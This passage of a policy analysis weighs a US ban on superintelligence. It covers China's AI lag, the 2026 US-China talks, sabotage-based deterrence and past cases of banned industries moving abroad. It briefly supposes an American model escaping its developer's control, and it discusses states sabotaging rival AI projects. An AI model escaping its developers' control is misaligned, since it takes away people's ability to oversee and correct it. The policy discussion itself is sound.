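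Other measures make the two countries look almost level. *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) cites a Stanford comparison from March in which the best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 points, or 2.7%. The ratings appear to come from people choosing between pairs of answers. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 39-point lead means that people prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. This shows that users often can't tell the models apart on everyday questions, but the ratings are a poor guide to which model could do months of research or break into a secure network.

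Tests that developers can see in advance also tend to understate how far behind the follower is. *How far behind are open models?* compares open models, which anyone can download, with the best closed ones on 17 benchmarks. The open models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, are four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows the same pattern. It beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 (scaling01, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). But British and American government testers found it well behind on hacking tasks (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

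For the abilities that worry supporters of a ban, seven or eight months is therefore a better estimate of the gap than two or three. Most of these measurements were made before OpenAI released Astra in September, so the gap may be larger at the end of 2026.

### How much Chinese progress depends on American work

A seven-month lag means Chinese developers could match the last American model about seven months after its release. The lag doesn't show how fast they would advance after that, with no newer American model to learn from.

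Rival labs learn partly through distillation, or training their models on the answers of American ones, which takes fewer resources than discovering how to produce equally good answers from scratch. They also learn from American publications and even from the news that a method works, as DeepSeek showed when it quickly responded to OpenAI's o1 with a reasoning model of its own.

After a ban, American companies would keep selling the models they already had, so Chinese developers could go on distilling them until they caught up. Barring Chinese customers would make distillation harder, though developers could use intermediaries.

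Nobody has measured how much of China's progress depends on American work, but that dependence would greatly affect how fast China advanced under a US ban. If Chinese developers slowed to 80% of their former speed after catching up, they would need 22 months from the start of a ban to reach the point Americans would otherwise have reached in a year. If they slowed to 25% of their former speed, they would need 55 months.

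Some evidence suggests that Chinese developers would keep progressing at a good pace. Hajdari reports that China has overtaken the United States in citations of its AI research and in patents, and most of DeepSeek's researchers had never worked abroad. But no Chinese model has led Epoch AI's index since 2023, so Chinese developers have no recent record of advancing the overall frontier themselves. Partly copying answers could explain their models' weaker results on private tests, but preparing for the public tests could explain them equally well.

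Chinese progress would probably slow but not stop. Researchers who can reproduce a frontier model in seven months understand it well enough to improve it, but they would have to pay for the failed experiments that American companies used to fund.

### What Beijing seems to want

China's government has not behaved as though it expected superintelligence soon and wanted to build it first. The clearest sign is that Beijing discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H200 chips even after President Trump had allowed the sales, and the licensed chips were still not moving by mid-September (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026). In November Bessent said there had been few Chinese orders because China was trying to build its own chip industry (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A government that thought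 the next two years would decide everything would probably have bought every H200 it could get. China's choice makes more sense if it expects a long competition and cares more about not depending on Washington.

China's economic plans emphasise diffusion, the spread of AI through ordinary industries and services. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets a target for AI agents and AI-enabled devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Existing models, or modest improvements on them, would take China much of the way to those targets. If China mainly wants wide use, it would lose less than the United States by accepting a limit on the most capable systems.

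President Xi Jinping has praised open-source AI as a "historic opportunity". Chinese developers publish many of their best models, which lets American competitors study them. Publishing them would be a strange way to seek permanent dominance, but it makes sense for a country in second place, because free models win users and reduce what the leader can charge. Open publication also makes a later ban harder to enforce.

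Xi has repeatedly said that AI must stay under human control. According to Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), he told Trump in September that the two countries could jointly prevent its misuse. In October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi called for "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026). China also signed the Bletchley Declaration, a 2023 statement on AI safety by 28 countries and the EU.

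China gives up very little by making these statements. Its rules are better evidence of what it is willing to impose on its own companies. A developer must pass government reviews of safety and content before releasing a model to the public, but the rules don't cover changes made after release or limit what a company may train. Because of the reviews, Beijing has officials who know the main developers and are used to refusing permission, which would help it enforce a training limit if it ever wanted one.

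Hajdari finds no sign that China wants to slow down. Many Chinese laboratories lack the computing power for extensive safety training and concentrate on capability instead. Kimi K3 has almost twice as many parameters as DeepSeek V4, released only about three months earlier. Chinese companies have also gone to great trouble to rent or smuggle the American chips that their government discourages them from buying openly.

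China is clearly trying to catch up, but there is much less evidence that it is trying to reach superintelligence first. In the model's terms, its leaders may value a lead (*B*) less than American officials assume, but they also seem to think disaster (*q*) is unlikely, since they have not given up any capability to avoid it. China would most likely respond to an American ban by welcoming it, praising human control of AI and letting its own companies keep developing frontier AI.

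### The talks of autumn 2026

The United States and China met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. The United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign-policy officials, a mismatch that Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* criticises. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue under the next American president, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

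Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing. On 20 September, Bessent opened new talks with Vice Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the Americans kept export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment out of the talks, although Beijing has consistently wanted to renegotiate those controls.

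Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with another round due in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "SI", for super intelligence, where China writes "AI". This could complicate any later agreement on superintelligence in the narrower sense, because the American government now uses the term for AI in general, including chatbots.

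On 10 November Bessent said that the two sides also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, The Express Tribune's *US, China to cooperate on managing AI risks* (2026) reports. A week later, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

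Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved. This extends the 2024 understanding beyond nuclear weapons, but neither side has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). China's account of the meeting did not describe any specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The agreement concerns how armed forces use AI, so either country could build a superintelligence without breaking it.

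The talks produced no limit on training, no definition of a dangerous system, and no right to inspect the other side's data centres. Trump told the Shenzhen meeting that he opposed global regulation that could stifle AI. China wants the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Going through the UN would be a slow way to negotiate a limit that initially needs only two countries.

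Leaving chips out also meant the Americans had little to offer. China has the most to gain from easier access to chips, and the United States has the most to gain from knowing what Chinese developers are doing with them. A serious agreement would probably have to trade chip access for that information. Instead, Washington tightened its chip rules the same week as the Shenzhen summit. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the AI talks began as part of the trade negotiations. A quarrel over tariffs could therefore interrupt them.

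The incident channel could still help a ban. If Chinese officials receive a detailed warning that an American model has escaped its developer's control, they may raise their estimate of the danger, and a conditional ban depends on that estimate. Exchanging test methods could also help by giving both governments the same way to recognise a dangerous system. Exchanging test results is riskier if Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman are right that competitors take more chances when they know how close the race is.

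### If AI speeds up the research

All the estimates of China's lag assume that progress continues at roughly its past pace. In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which used internal data from Anthropic. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

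Faster AI development could widen the American lead or end it sooner, depending on which country speeds up. Suppose Chinese developers are seven months behind. If the Americans work at double speed for a year and the Chinese do not, the gap grows to 19 months of work at the Chinese pace, and an American halt at that point would delay progress at the frontier by about 19 months. But if the Americans stop now and the Chinese double their speed, the Chinese close the gap in three and a half months.

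The United States has the advantage for now because automated researchers need many chips and China is short of them. The Council on Foreign Relations thinks the American lead may already be growing for this reason. But a ban would stop American companies from using this advantage, while Chinese developers could still use their best models to develop the next ones. If those models let them work at four times the old pace, they would be a year's normal progress ahead three months after catching up.

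A country with a ban would then have very little time to reverse it. A review every year or two, which might be often enough at the old pace, would come too late. The government would need current information about Chinese progress and a plan for resuming development quickly, and both would make the ban look less permanent to China.

METR's estimate covers only one company and tasks with clear goals, where AI improves fastest, so it may overstate the speed-up in research as a whole. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it believed the evidence could help other developers accelerate. If Anthropic is right, keeping such methods secret would help an American ban protect the country's lead, but it would also make it harder for China to confirm that American researchers had stopped.

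### Other countries

Very few other countries could take the lead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries working towards artificial general intelligence, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of these projects have far too little computing power to reach the frontier. But the paper warns that when many groups can each take a dangerous step, the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everyone. A ban in one or even two countries would not stop that problem from growing as training became cheaper.

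In the short run, other countries matter more as customers and allies. If American models stopped improving, foreign governments and companies would have more reason to adopt Chinese ones. China is already preparing to lead those countries. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, with 29 founding members that include Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan. No major Western democracy joined. Xi promised 5,000 training places for people from developing countries over five years.

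The United States is competing for the same countries. In a July cable, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats to promote American AI products and to call attempts to build rival systems from scratch a waste of money, according to Hajdari. After an American ban, diplomats would have to promote products that were falling behind while asking their hosts to give up better ones. A joint American and Chinese limit would make their job easier, because no third country could then turn to the other superpower for a stronger model.

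### Threatening each other's projects

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a different way to restrain a rival. They expect that if a state came close to building an AI system that would let it dominate other states, its rivals would sabotage the project. Rivals could start with spying and covert interference, then attack data centres through computer networks, and finally bomb them. If every government knows this, none should try for dominance. The authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think something like it already exists.

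The threat of sabotage could fill a gap in a national ban, since it works even against a country that has signed no agreement. In the high-risk version of the model, China gains only 10 by racing alone, so even a modest expected loss from sabotage would make it stop. In the low-risk version it gains 45, so the threat would have to be much stronger.

*Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, questions the comparison with nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack that everyone can see. Sabotage would have to happen before the dangerous system existed, based on intelligence about activity inside a data centre, and officials could easily strike too early or too late. The target could also copy its model to other sites beforehand, or retaliate against something else.

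A threat to bomb data centres in China might not be believable, because China has nuclear weapons. Covert sabotage is more plausible, but China might mistake it for an ordinary fault and carry on, or discover it and move the work underground, which would leave outsiders knowing less about the project's safety.

An American ban would also change the balance of threats. The United States would no longer have a frontier project for China to sabotage, so China would have to threaten American power stations or banks instead, and a dispute about AI could spread more quickly. But a government that had stopped its own developers could more easily claim that it was acting to prevent a disaster and not to protect its lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that carefully designed deterrence might have a place alongside cooperation. Deterrence would be safest with an agreed limit on training, because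 both governments would then know how to avoid an attack.

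## Where banned activities went in the past

Governments have often restricted activities that stayed legal in other countries. Researchers and industry analysts have measured how much of the work moved in several of these cases. Two of the best documented involve large computing facilities.

### Singapore's pause on data centres

Singapore's government stopped approving new data centres in 2019, though it did not confirm this until late 2020. The country has little land or renewable energy, and data centres were using 7% of its electricity. DCD (2022), a trade magazine, reports that officials had approved 768 megawatts of new capacity on state land in five years, up from 307 in the five years before. The pause ended in January 2022 and never applied to existing sites. The Ministry of Trade and Industry counted more than 70 of these, with a total capacity of about 1,000 megawatts, in *Written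 reply to PQ on data centres* (2022).

Builders turned to Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore. W.Media's *Johor* (2024) reports that the state's data centre capacity grew from 10 megawatts at the start of 2021 to more than 1,500 in 2024, though the two numbers aren't really comparable because the second includes sites that were under construction or only planned. DC Byte, the research firm that supplied the data, put the total at nearly 1,600 megawatts in February 2024, most of it unbuilt (*Data Centres in Johor*). According to AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026), Johor's plans would multiply current capacity by eight, to 7,000 megawatts, which implies that about 875 megawatts were running in mid-2026.

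| | Singapore | Johor | Johor's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | about 1,000 MW | 10 MW | 1% |
| 2026 | about 1,400 MW | about 875 MW | 38% |

The 2026 figure for Singapore comes from Pinsent Masons' *Singapore and Malaysia approach data centre development with different strategies*. Singapore may have grown less than the table suggests. In 2024 the research firm BMI raised its estimate for the country from 876 to 1,400 megawatts. The Star's *Singapore unlikely to draw large data centre investments* reports that the new number probably includes cloud companies' private sites, whose size the companies don't usually disclose.

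Batam, an Indonesian island near Singapore, gained much less. BMI put its capacity at 285 megawatts in 2024, and W.Media's *Johor still dominates growth story in SIJORI* (2025) reports a pipeline of more than 460 megawatts.

Some of Johor's growth plainly moved there from Singapore. Bridge Data Centres had intended to expand in Singapore. When the pause stopped it, the company sped up its Malaysian plans and then announced a 100-megawatt campus in Johor. If Singapore had kept approving 768 megawatts every five years, it would have added nearly as much by 2026 as Johor did. But Singapore could hardly have fit the 7,000 megawatts that Johor now plans, and much of that growth would therefore have gone elsewhere anyway.

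Johor also had cheaper land and electricity. In 2023 Malaysia introduced a fast track for power connections that cut the lead time for a new data centre from three or four years to as little as 12 months. It also offers tax allowances worth 60% to 100% of qualifying investment. Demand for AI computing was rising everywhere. Most of the building came after the pause had ended, although Singapore was still rationing new capacity. It planned to allow only 60 megawatts in its first round after the pause and awarded about 80.

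Singapore kept its existing data centres and the work that most needed to be there. Chow, Lai and Liu (2023), in *Green FinTech and Data Centres in Singapore*, interviewed 31 people in the industry. They expected AI to stay, along with financial trading and other work that needs very fast responses or holds sensitive data, while storage, video streaming and social media moved to cheaper places. AI that answers customers' questions may stay, but a training run doesn't need to be near its users, and by 2025 DC Byte described Johor's 200-to-300-megawatt campuses as well suited to AI.

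Johor has since become less welcoming to data centres. Residents have protested, and in late 2025 the state banned two types that use a lot of water. A property analyst told AsiaOne that investors were asking about Thailand instead, but Thailand has also paused many projects while it writes new standards.

### China's ban on bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners run specialised computers that make huge numbers of guesses at a mathematical puzzle, and the first to find an answer earns new bitcoins. The hashrate is the combined guessing speed of all the machines worldwide. Anyone can estimate it from how quickly miners find answers, but working out where the machines are is much harder.

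China banned Bitcoin mining in June 2021. Researchers at Cambridge Judge Business School had been using data from four mining pools, which are groups of miners who share their earnings, to track where mining took place. The later figures in this table come from Hashrate Index, a data service owned by the mining company Luxor.

| Date | China's share | US share |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | 4.1% |
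| April 2021 | 46% | 16.8% |
| August 2021 | 0% | 35.4% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | 37.8% |
| Late 2025 | 14.1% | 37.8% |
| Mid-2026 | 12.2% | 36.7% |

*New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) shows that China's share of bitcoin mining had fallen by almost 30 percentage points before the ban. Comparing 2019 with 2022 would therefore exaggerate the ban's effect.

The immediate effect was still very large. The world's hashrate fell by 38% in June 2021, roughly China's share just before the crackdown, according to *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021). By 21 December it was almost back to its earlier level. American, Kazakh and Russian miners gained the most at first. Nobody tracked individual machines, so it is unclear how much of the recovery came from Chinese machines that had moved and how much from new ones.

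China's reported share of zero for August 2021 is almost certainly wrong. In September it jumped to 22%, and nobody could have built that many hidden sites in a month. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) offers the more likely explanation that many miners kept operating but used foreign internet connections to hide their location, then grew confident enough to use Chinese ones again. Over the same period the pools reported substantial mining in Germany and Ireland, where the researchers knew of hardly any. So some of the mining that seemed to leave China never did. The world total did fall, though, because it is estimated from how quickly miners find answers, which a false address can't change. Most Chinese machines probably stopped in June, and some restarted in secret.

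The four pools also covered only about 37% of the world's hashrate, and Cambridge's map has no data from after January 2022. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) surveyed 49 mining companies instead, but obtained no figures for China. In that survey, 75% of mining was in the United States, but the report also cites an estimate of 36%. Hashrate Index combines pool data with data on machine sales and software use (*Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026*). Its estimates are the best recent ones, but they come from a company that sells services to miners.

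Bitcoin mining in China has grown since the 2021 ban, if the available estimates are roughly right. *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) puts China's hashrate at about 115 exahashes (115 billion billion guesses) a second, while Cambridge's figures for January 2022 imply about 40. Newer machines make more guesses with the same electricity, so the number of machines has probably grown much less. Cheap power and a boom in data-centre building have drawn miners back, according to *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* (LexisNexis, 2025). The ban pushed a large part of the industry abroad within six months but did not end mining in China.

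Mining moved so quickly because the machines are easy to transport. Before the ban, Chinese miners moved them from Xinjiang to Sichuan every rainy season to use cheap hydropower. In 2020, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 15% to 61% within one season. Each machine can also work alone, so a miner can spread a thousand of them across small sites without reducing their output, whereas chips that train an AI model constantly exchange results. A new mining machine cost about $6,300 in 2025, compared with $34,000 for an H100 AI chip at launch.

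Kazakhstan more than doubled its share of world Bitcoin mining between April and August 2021. Then it ran short of electricity, raised taxes on miners and began closing unregistered sites. By mid-2026 it had dropped out of the top ten mining countries.

### Stem cells

In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Scientists could use federal money only for cell lines that already existed. They could still work on newer ones with private or state money, so the policy was much weaker than a ban.

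Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured the effect using later papers that cited the field's important early work. They compared American papers with papers from elsewhere, and stem cell research with similar fields that the policy didn't affect. American stem cell research fell 35% to 40% below the expected level. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and then it shrank. Researchers at elite American universities, and Americans who worked with foreign partners, produced most of the recovery.

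This method measures where follow-on research took place, so it can't show how many scientists emigrated. At least one prominent researcher, Roger Pedersen of the University of California, San Francisco, moved to Cambridge in 2001, but he announced his decision before Bush announced the policy. Most scientists seem to have stayed and found other money or foreign collaborators. California voters approved $3 billion for stem-cell research in 2004, and the federal limits lasted until 2009.

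American AI researchers would not have that option under a ban that covered all funding, so more of them might leave than stem-cell scientists did. The study is more useful as evidence about delay. Even a mild restriction held back American work for a couple of years, and the scientists with the most money and the best connections recovered fastest.

### Embryos

Since late 2015, Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering any application to start a pregnancy using an embryo with deliberate, heritable changes to its DNA. American clinics therefore cannot legally offer such treatments.

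In 2015, a few months before Congress acted, a New York fertility doctor, John Zhang, treated a Jordanian couple whose children had died of Leigh syndrome, an inherited disease. In New York, his team moved the nucleus of the mother's egg into a donor's egg that had healthy mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. The FDA already required clinics to get its permission for such treatment, and Zhang did not have it. His team transferred the embryo to the mother in Mexico, where no law clearly prohibited it, and a healthy boy was born in April 2016. Only the transfer had to happen abroad, and it needed one embryo and a small clinic. In 2017 the FDA told Zhang that he could not export such embryos without its permission and that he should stop marketing the technique. By then clinics in other countries were offering it. A clinic in Kyiv used a related method to treat infertility.

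Nobody knows what share of this work moved, because there is no international register of such births. Britain legalised the technique for mitochondrial disease in 2015, and doctors in Newcastle reported eight births ten years later. Their programme was slower than the Mexican one, but it had a regulator and planned to follow the children's health. Patients who went elsewhere often had no regulator or planned follow-up, so part of the activity moved to places with less oversight.

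Embryo gene editing may also move to permissive countries. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive, a San Francisco start-up with $30 million, had looked at countries where it might be allowed to edit embryos, including the United Arab Emirates. The company said it was doing preliminary research and would not proceed unless the method proved safe. Privately funded laboratory work on embryos remains legal in the United States. The reporting is evidence that founders look for permissive countries, but it doesn't describe any work that had moved.

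### Encryption

In the 1990s, American companies could develop and sell strong encryption at home but needed government permission to export it. For most of the decade, they could freely export mass-market software only if its keys were short, typically 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and in January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found one such key in three and a half hours using a network of university computers.

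Foreign companies sold encryption products that US export controls kept American companies from selling abroad. Hoffman and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations*, counted 805 encryption products made in 35 other countries, up from 656 eighteen months earlier. At least 167 used strong methods. The count probably included some obscure products, and it doesn't measure how much business American companies lost. The growth of the internet was also raising demand for encryption, so the controls weren't the only cause of the increase. The United States relaxed the controls in 2000, and when Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar repeated the survey in 2016, about two-thirds of the 865 products they found were still foreign.

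American know-how also got out legally. The makers of PGP, an email encryption program, published its source code as printed books, which the export rules did not cover. Volunteers in Europe then scanned the pages back into computers. In 1999 RSA Data Security, a leading American vendor, began selling strong encryption through an Australian subsidiary. It hired two local programmers who had already written their own version of the main protocol for secure websites.

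The controls had some effect because American companies dominated the software market. For several years, many people abroad used browsers with weak encryption, the version they could easily get. But a few good programmers with ordinary computers could build a substitute, whereas building a frontier AI model takes far greater resources.

### What economists find

Economists have more evidence from environmental rules, which raise costs in one country but not in competing countries. They call the resulting movement of industry the pollution haven effect and usually find that it is real but modest.

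- Hanna (2010) studied American multinationals under the Clean Air Act. The companies that the law affected increased their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%.
- Levinson and Taylor (2008) compared 130 American manufacturing industries between 1977 and 1986. Those whose pollution costs rose most also had the largest increases in net imports from Canada and Mexico. For the average industry, the regulations explained about a tenth of the growth in trade.
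- Aichele and Felbermayr (2015) estimated that countries with binding targets under the Kyoto climate agreement imported about 8% more carbon, in the form of goods, from countries without them.

Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017) reviewed this literature and concluded that the effects are small compared with other influences on where companies produce, and are concentrated in a few industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy.

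Industries differ widely from this average. Ederington, Levinson and Minier (2005) found that regulation affects trade more in "footloose" industries, which have low transport costs, little fixed investment in plants and less need to be near related companies. For example, US exports of used batteries to Mexico for recycling rose sharply after the United States tightened its limit on lead in the air in 2009. Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen (2022) found that lead pollution fell around the American recycling plants and that babies born near the Mexican ones were less healthy. The industry could move because trucks could carry the batteries to existing plants in a country with weaker rules.

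These numbers probably understate how much AI development a ban would push abroad. Environmental rules usually add a few per cent to a company's costs, so it can stay and keep its workers, suppliers and customers. A developer that stayed in a country with a ban could sell its existing models but could not build the next one. On the other hand, an AI company that tried to leave might be breaking the law, unlike a factory owner who moves to avoid pollution rules.

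### What makes an activity move

The activities that moved fastest had some combination of portable equipment, a willing host, a small team and no barrier to leaving. Frontier AI has some of these features.

| What helps an activity move | Clearest past case | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Portable equipment | Bitcoin machines | Medium: chips are easy to carry, large data centres are not |
| A willing host | Johor | High at first, less certain later |
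| A small team | Encryption, fertility clinics | Low at the frontier, higher for developers who copy it |
| No barrier to exit | China's miners | Low if the US government uses its powers, high if it doesn't |

**Equipment.** The smuggling of chips into China suggests that they can travel almost as easily as mining machines. But a miner can use a shed with a power line, while a frontier training run needs tens or hundreds of megawatts at one site or a few well-connected sites. Johor's experience suggests that buildings and electricity might not delay a determined host for long. One developer there finished the first phase of a 150-megawatt campus 14 months after buying the land. Even a small part of Johor's present capacity could power a 41-megawatt run on the newest chips. The host would still have to obtain enough of those chips.

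The comparison with bitcoin is weakest on the supply of equipment. Chinese companies made most of the world's mining machines, and Beijing let them keep selling abroad after the ban. Miners who left, and foreigners who took their place, could buy as many as they could afford. If the United States banned frontier AI and also controlled chip sales, it would withhold the equipment that AI developers abroad needed most. No government in the other cases restricted an activity at home and also cut off the supplies foreigners needed to continue it.

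Britain has already tried to attract Anthropic, and Gulf states are paying for very large data centres. But Johor became stricter about data centres, and Kazakhstan about bitcoin mining, when residents or the electricity grid began to suffer. A host country might tolerate more disruption for an AI laboratory, which would bring prestige and perhaps military power that bitcoin mining and ordinary data centres don't offer. The host would also face much more pressure from Washington than Malaysia did from Singapore, which never threatened it over data centres.

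**Teams.** Zhang needed one clinic, and two programmers could write an encryption library. DeepSeek's main papers name 356 researchers, and the largest American developers employ thousands of people. A group that size is hard to move quickly or quietly. However, a team that only wanted to reproduce last year's best model could be much smaller, especially if AI did some of the research. Over time, that would make frontier AI more like encryption, because people abroad could build their own version without anyone leaving the United States.

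**Barriers to exit.** China wanted cryptocurrency miners to stop and didn't much mind where they went. Singapore was happy for data centres to open in neighbouring countries. The United States never tried to keep stem-cell scientists from emigrating, but it could use its existing powers over exports and money to make it harder for an AI company to leave. US export controls on encryption are the best guide to how such a barrier might work. They slowed large companies, which had too much to lose by breaking the law, but did much less to stop the spread of ideas and gave foreign competitors a protected market.

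Past cases suggest that an existing American developer would move more slowly than bitcoin miners did, if it could move at all, and that new developers abroad are more likely to continue the work. These cases are a poor guide to how long that would take, because miners, who needed six months, and Johor, which needed about five years, could both buy whatever equipment they wanted. The cases people study are also biased toward industries that moved, since those attract more attention than industries that quietly shrink.

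## Past renunciations and whether other states followed

China did not ask other countries to follow when it banned bitcoin mining, nor did Singapore when it paused data centres. But a government that gives up a weapon or a harmful chemical usually hopes that others will too. The United States has been the first country, or nearly the first, to give one up several times since 1969, and the results have varied widely.

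### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, and three months later he added toxins. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) collects the internal documents behind the decision. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird had asked for a review because he expected public criticism, and the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had sent the White House studies arguing that the weapons were risky and of limited use. The Pentagon could still do defensive research, including work on offensive uses if defence required it.

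At first the Soviet Union seemed to follow. In 1971 it dropped its demand that any treaty also cover chemical weapons, and in 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention and became one of the treaty's three custodians. *Dead Hand* (Hoffman, 2012) recounts how Soviet leaders then secretly expanded their programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

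Cheating was easy because the convention had no inspections, and a laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons. Soviet officials also suspected the Americans of cheating, with some grounds, since the CIA had kept a small stockpile, including 100 grams of anthrax, in violation of Nixon's order. Wampler thinks such revelations were probably an important motive for the Soviet programme. But a Senate committee exposed the stockpile in 1975, when the Soviet expansion was already under way, so the news could only have confirmed a suspicion Soviet leaders had already acted on.

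It is hard to show that the United States lost much by renouncing biological weapons. It could still deter a biological attack with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had a biological programme long before 1969 and would presumably have kept it whatever Nixon did. The main harm was that American officials overestimated how effective the treaty was, and so did less to prepare vaccines and treatments for the diseases Soviet scientists were working on.

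Nixon may also have wanted to discourage poorer countries from acquiring a cheap substitute for nuclear weapons. His message was that biological weapons were not worth acquiring, which Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* calls misleading because secret American field trials had shown that they could kill on a huge scale. The message did not convince everyone, since Iraq and South Africa ran programmes in the 1980s. An American ban on superintelligence would send a similar message, and other governments might be no easier to convince.

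### The nuclear test pause of 1958

In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of nuclear tests, announced that it would stop testing and invited other countries to do the same. The United States and Britain were about to begin their own series and went ahead, so the Soviet Union resumed in the autumn. All three then stopped in November while they negotiated a treaty. France did not join them and tested its first bomb in 1960.

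The talks stalled over inspections. JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that Soviet leaders feared inspectors would discover how much they had exaggerated the number of nuclear weapons they could deliver. The Soviets insisted on a veto over inspections, according to the US State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, while American officials worried that the Soviets were already testing in secret. Some people in Washington also wanted to resume testing, and Burr and Montford (2003) describe the pressure on Presidents Eisenhower and Kennedy to allow tests of small battlefield weapons.

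On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear tests, and it carried out three within a week. According to Realtime1960s' *Khrushchev Blames West for Soviet Nuclear Tests*, Khrushchev said Western threats of war over Germany had forced him to resume. A dispute over another issue can therefore end a pause in testing, or at least provide an excuse for ending it.

The Soviet Union had prepared to resume testing, and this gave it an advantage. In about two months it carried out more than 50 tests, including one of a 50-megaton bomb, the largest ever exploded. The United States resumed with a small underground explosion in Nevada on 15 September and did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962. But it had far more deliverable weapons than the Soviet Union throughout, so the surprise did little lasting harm.

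Two years later the three countries agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect tests from outside the others' territory. They left underground tests legal because they could not agree on how to inspect for them. To win over the Senate, Kennedy promised to keep the weapons laboratories strong, continue testing underground, improve detection and stay ready to resume atmospheric tests.

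### The test pauses of the 1990s

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear testing again in October 1991, and France paused its tests in April 1992. That autumn Congress passed a law that paused American tests for nine months, allowed a small number after that, and banned them after September 1996 unless another country tested. Britain had to stop too because it used the American site in Nevada. President Clinton extended the pause in 1993, so the United States never conducted the tests the law allowed.

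China kept testing nuclear weapons until July 1996. France broke its pause and carried out six more tests in 1995 and 1996. Hall (2026) writes in *30 years later* that the two countries' insistence on final tests strained negotiations over the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty. Both then stopped testing and signed the treaty in September 1996.

This pause lasted partly because the Cold War had ended and the leading countries had little left to learn from testing. The United States had carried out more than 1,000 tests and the Soviet Union more than 700. China had carried out fewer than 50 and stopped only after finishing the tests it thought it needed. Seismometers abroad could detect all but very small explosions. Countries without nuclear weapons also pressed for a test ban when they agreed in 1995 to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely.

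The Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* notes that the treaty has still not taken effect. All 44 countries named in the treaty must ratify it first, but the United States and China have not, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Коммерсантъ's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reports 179 ratifications in total. Voluntary pauses on testing have still achieved most of what the treaty was meant to do. India and Pakistan tested in 1998 and North Korea between 2006 and 2017, but no other country has openly tested since 1996.

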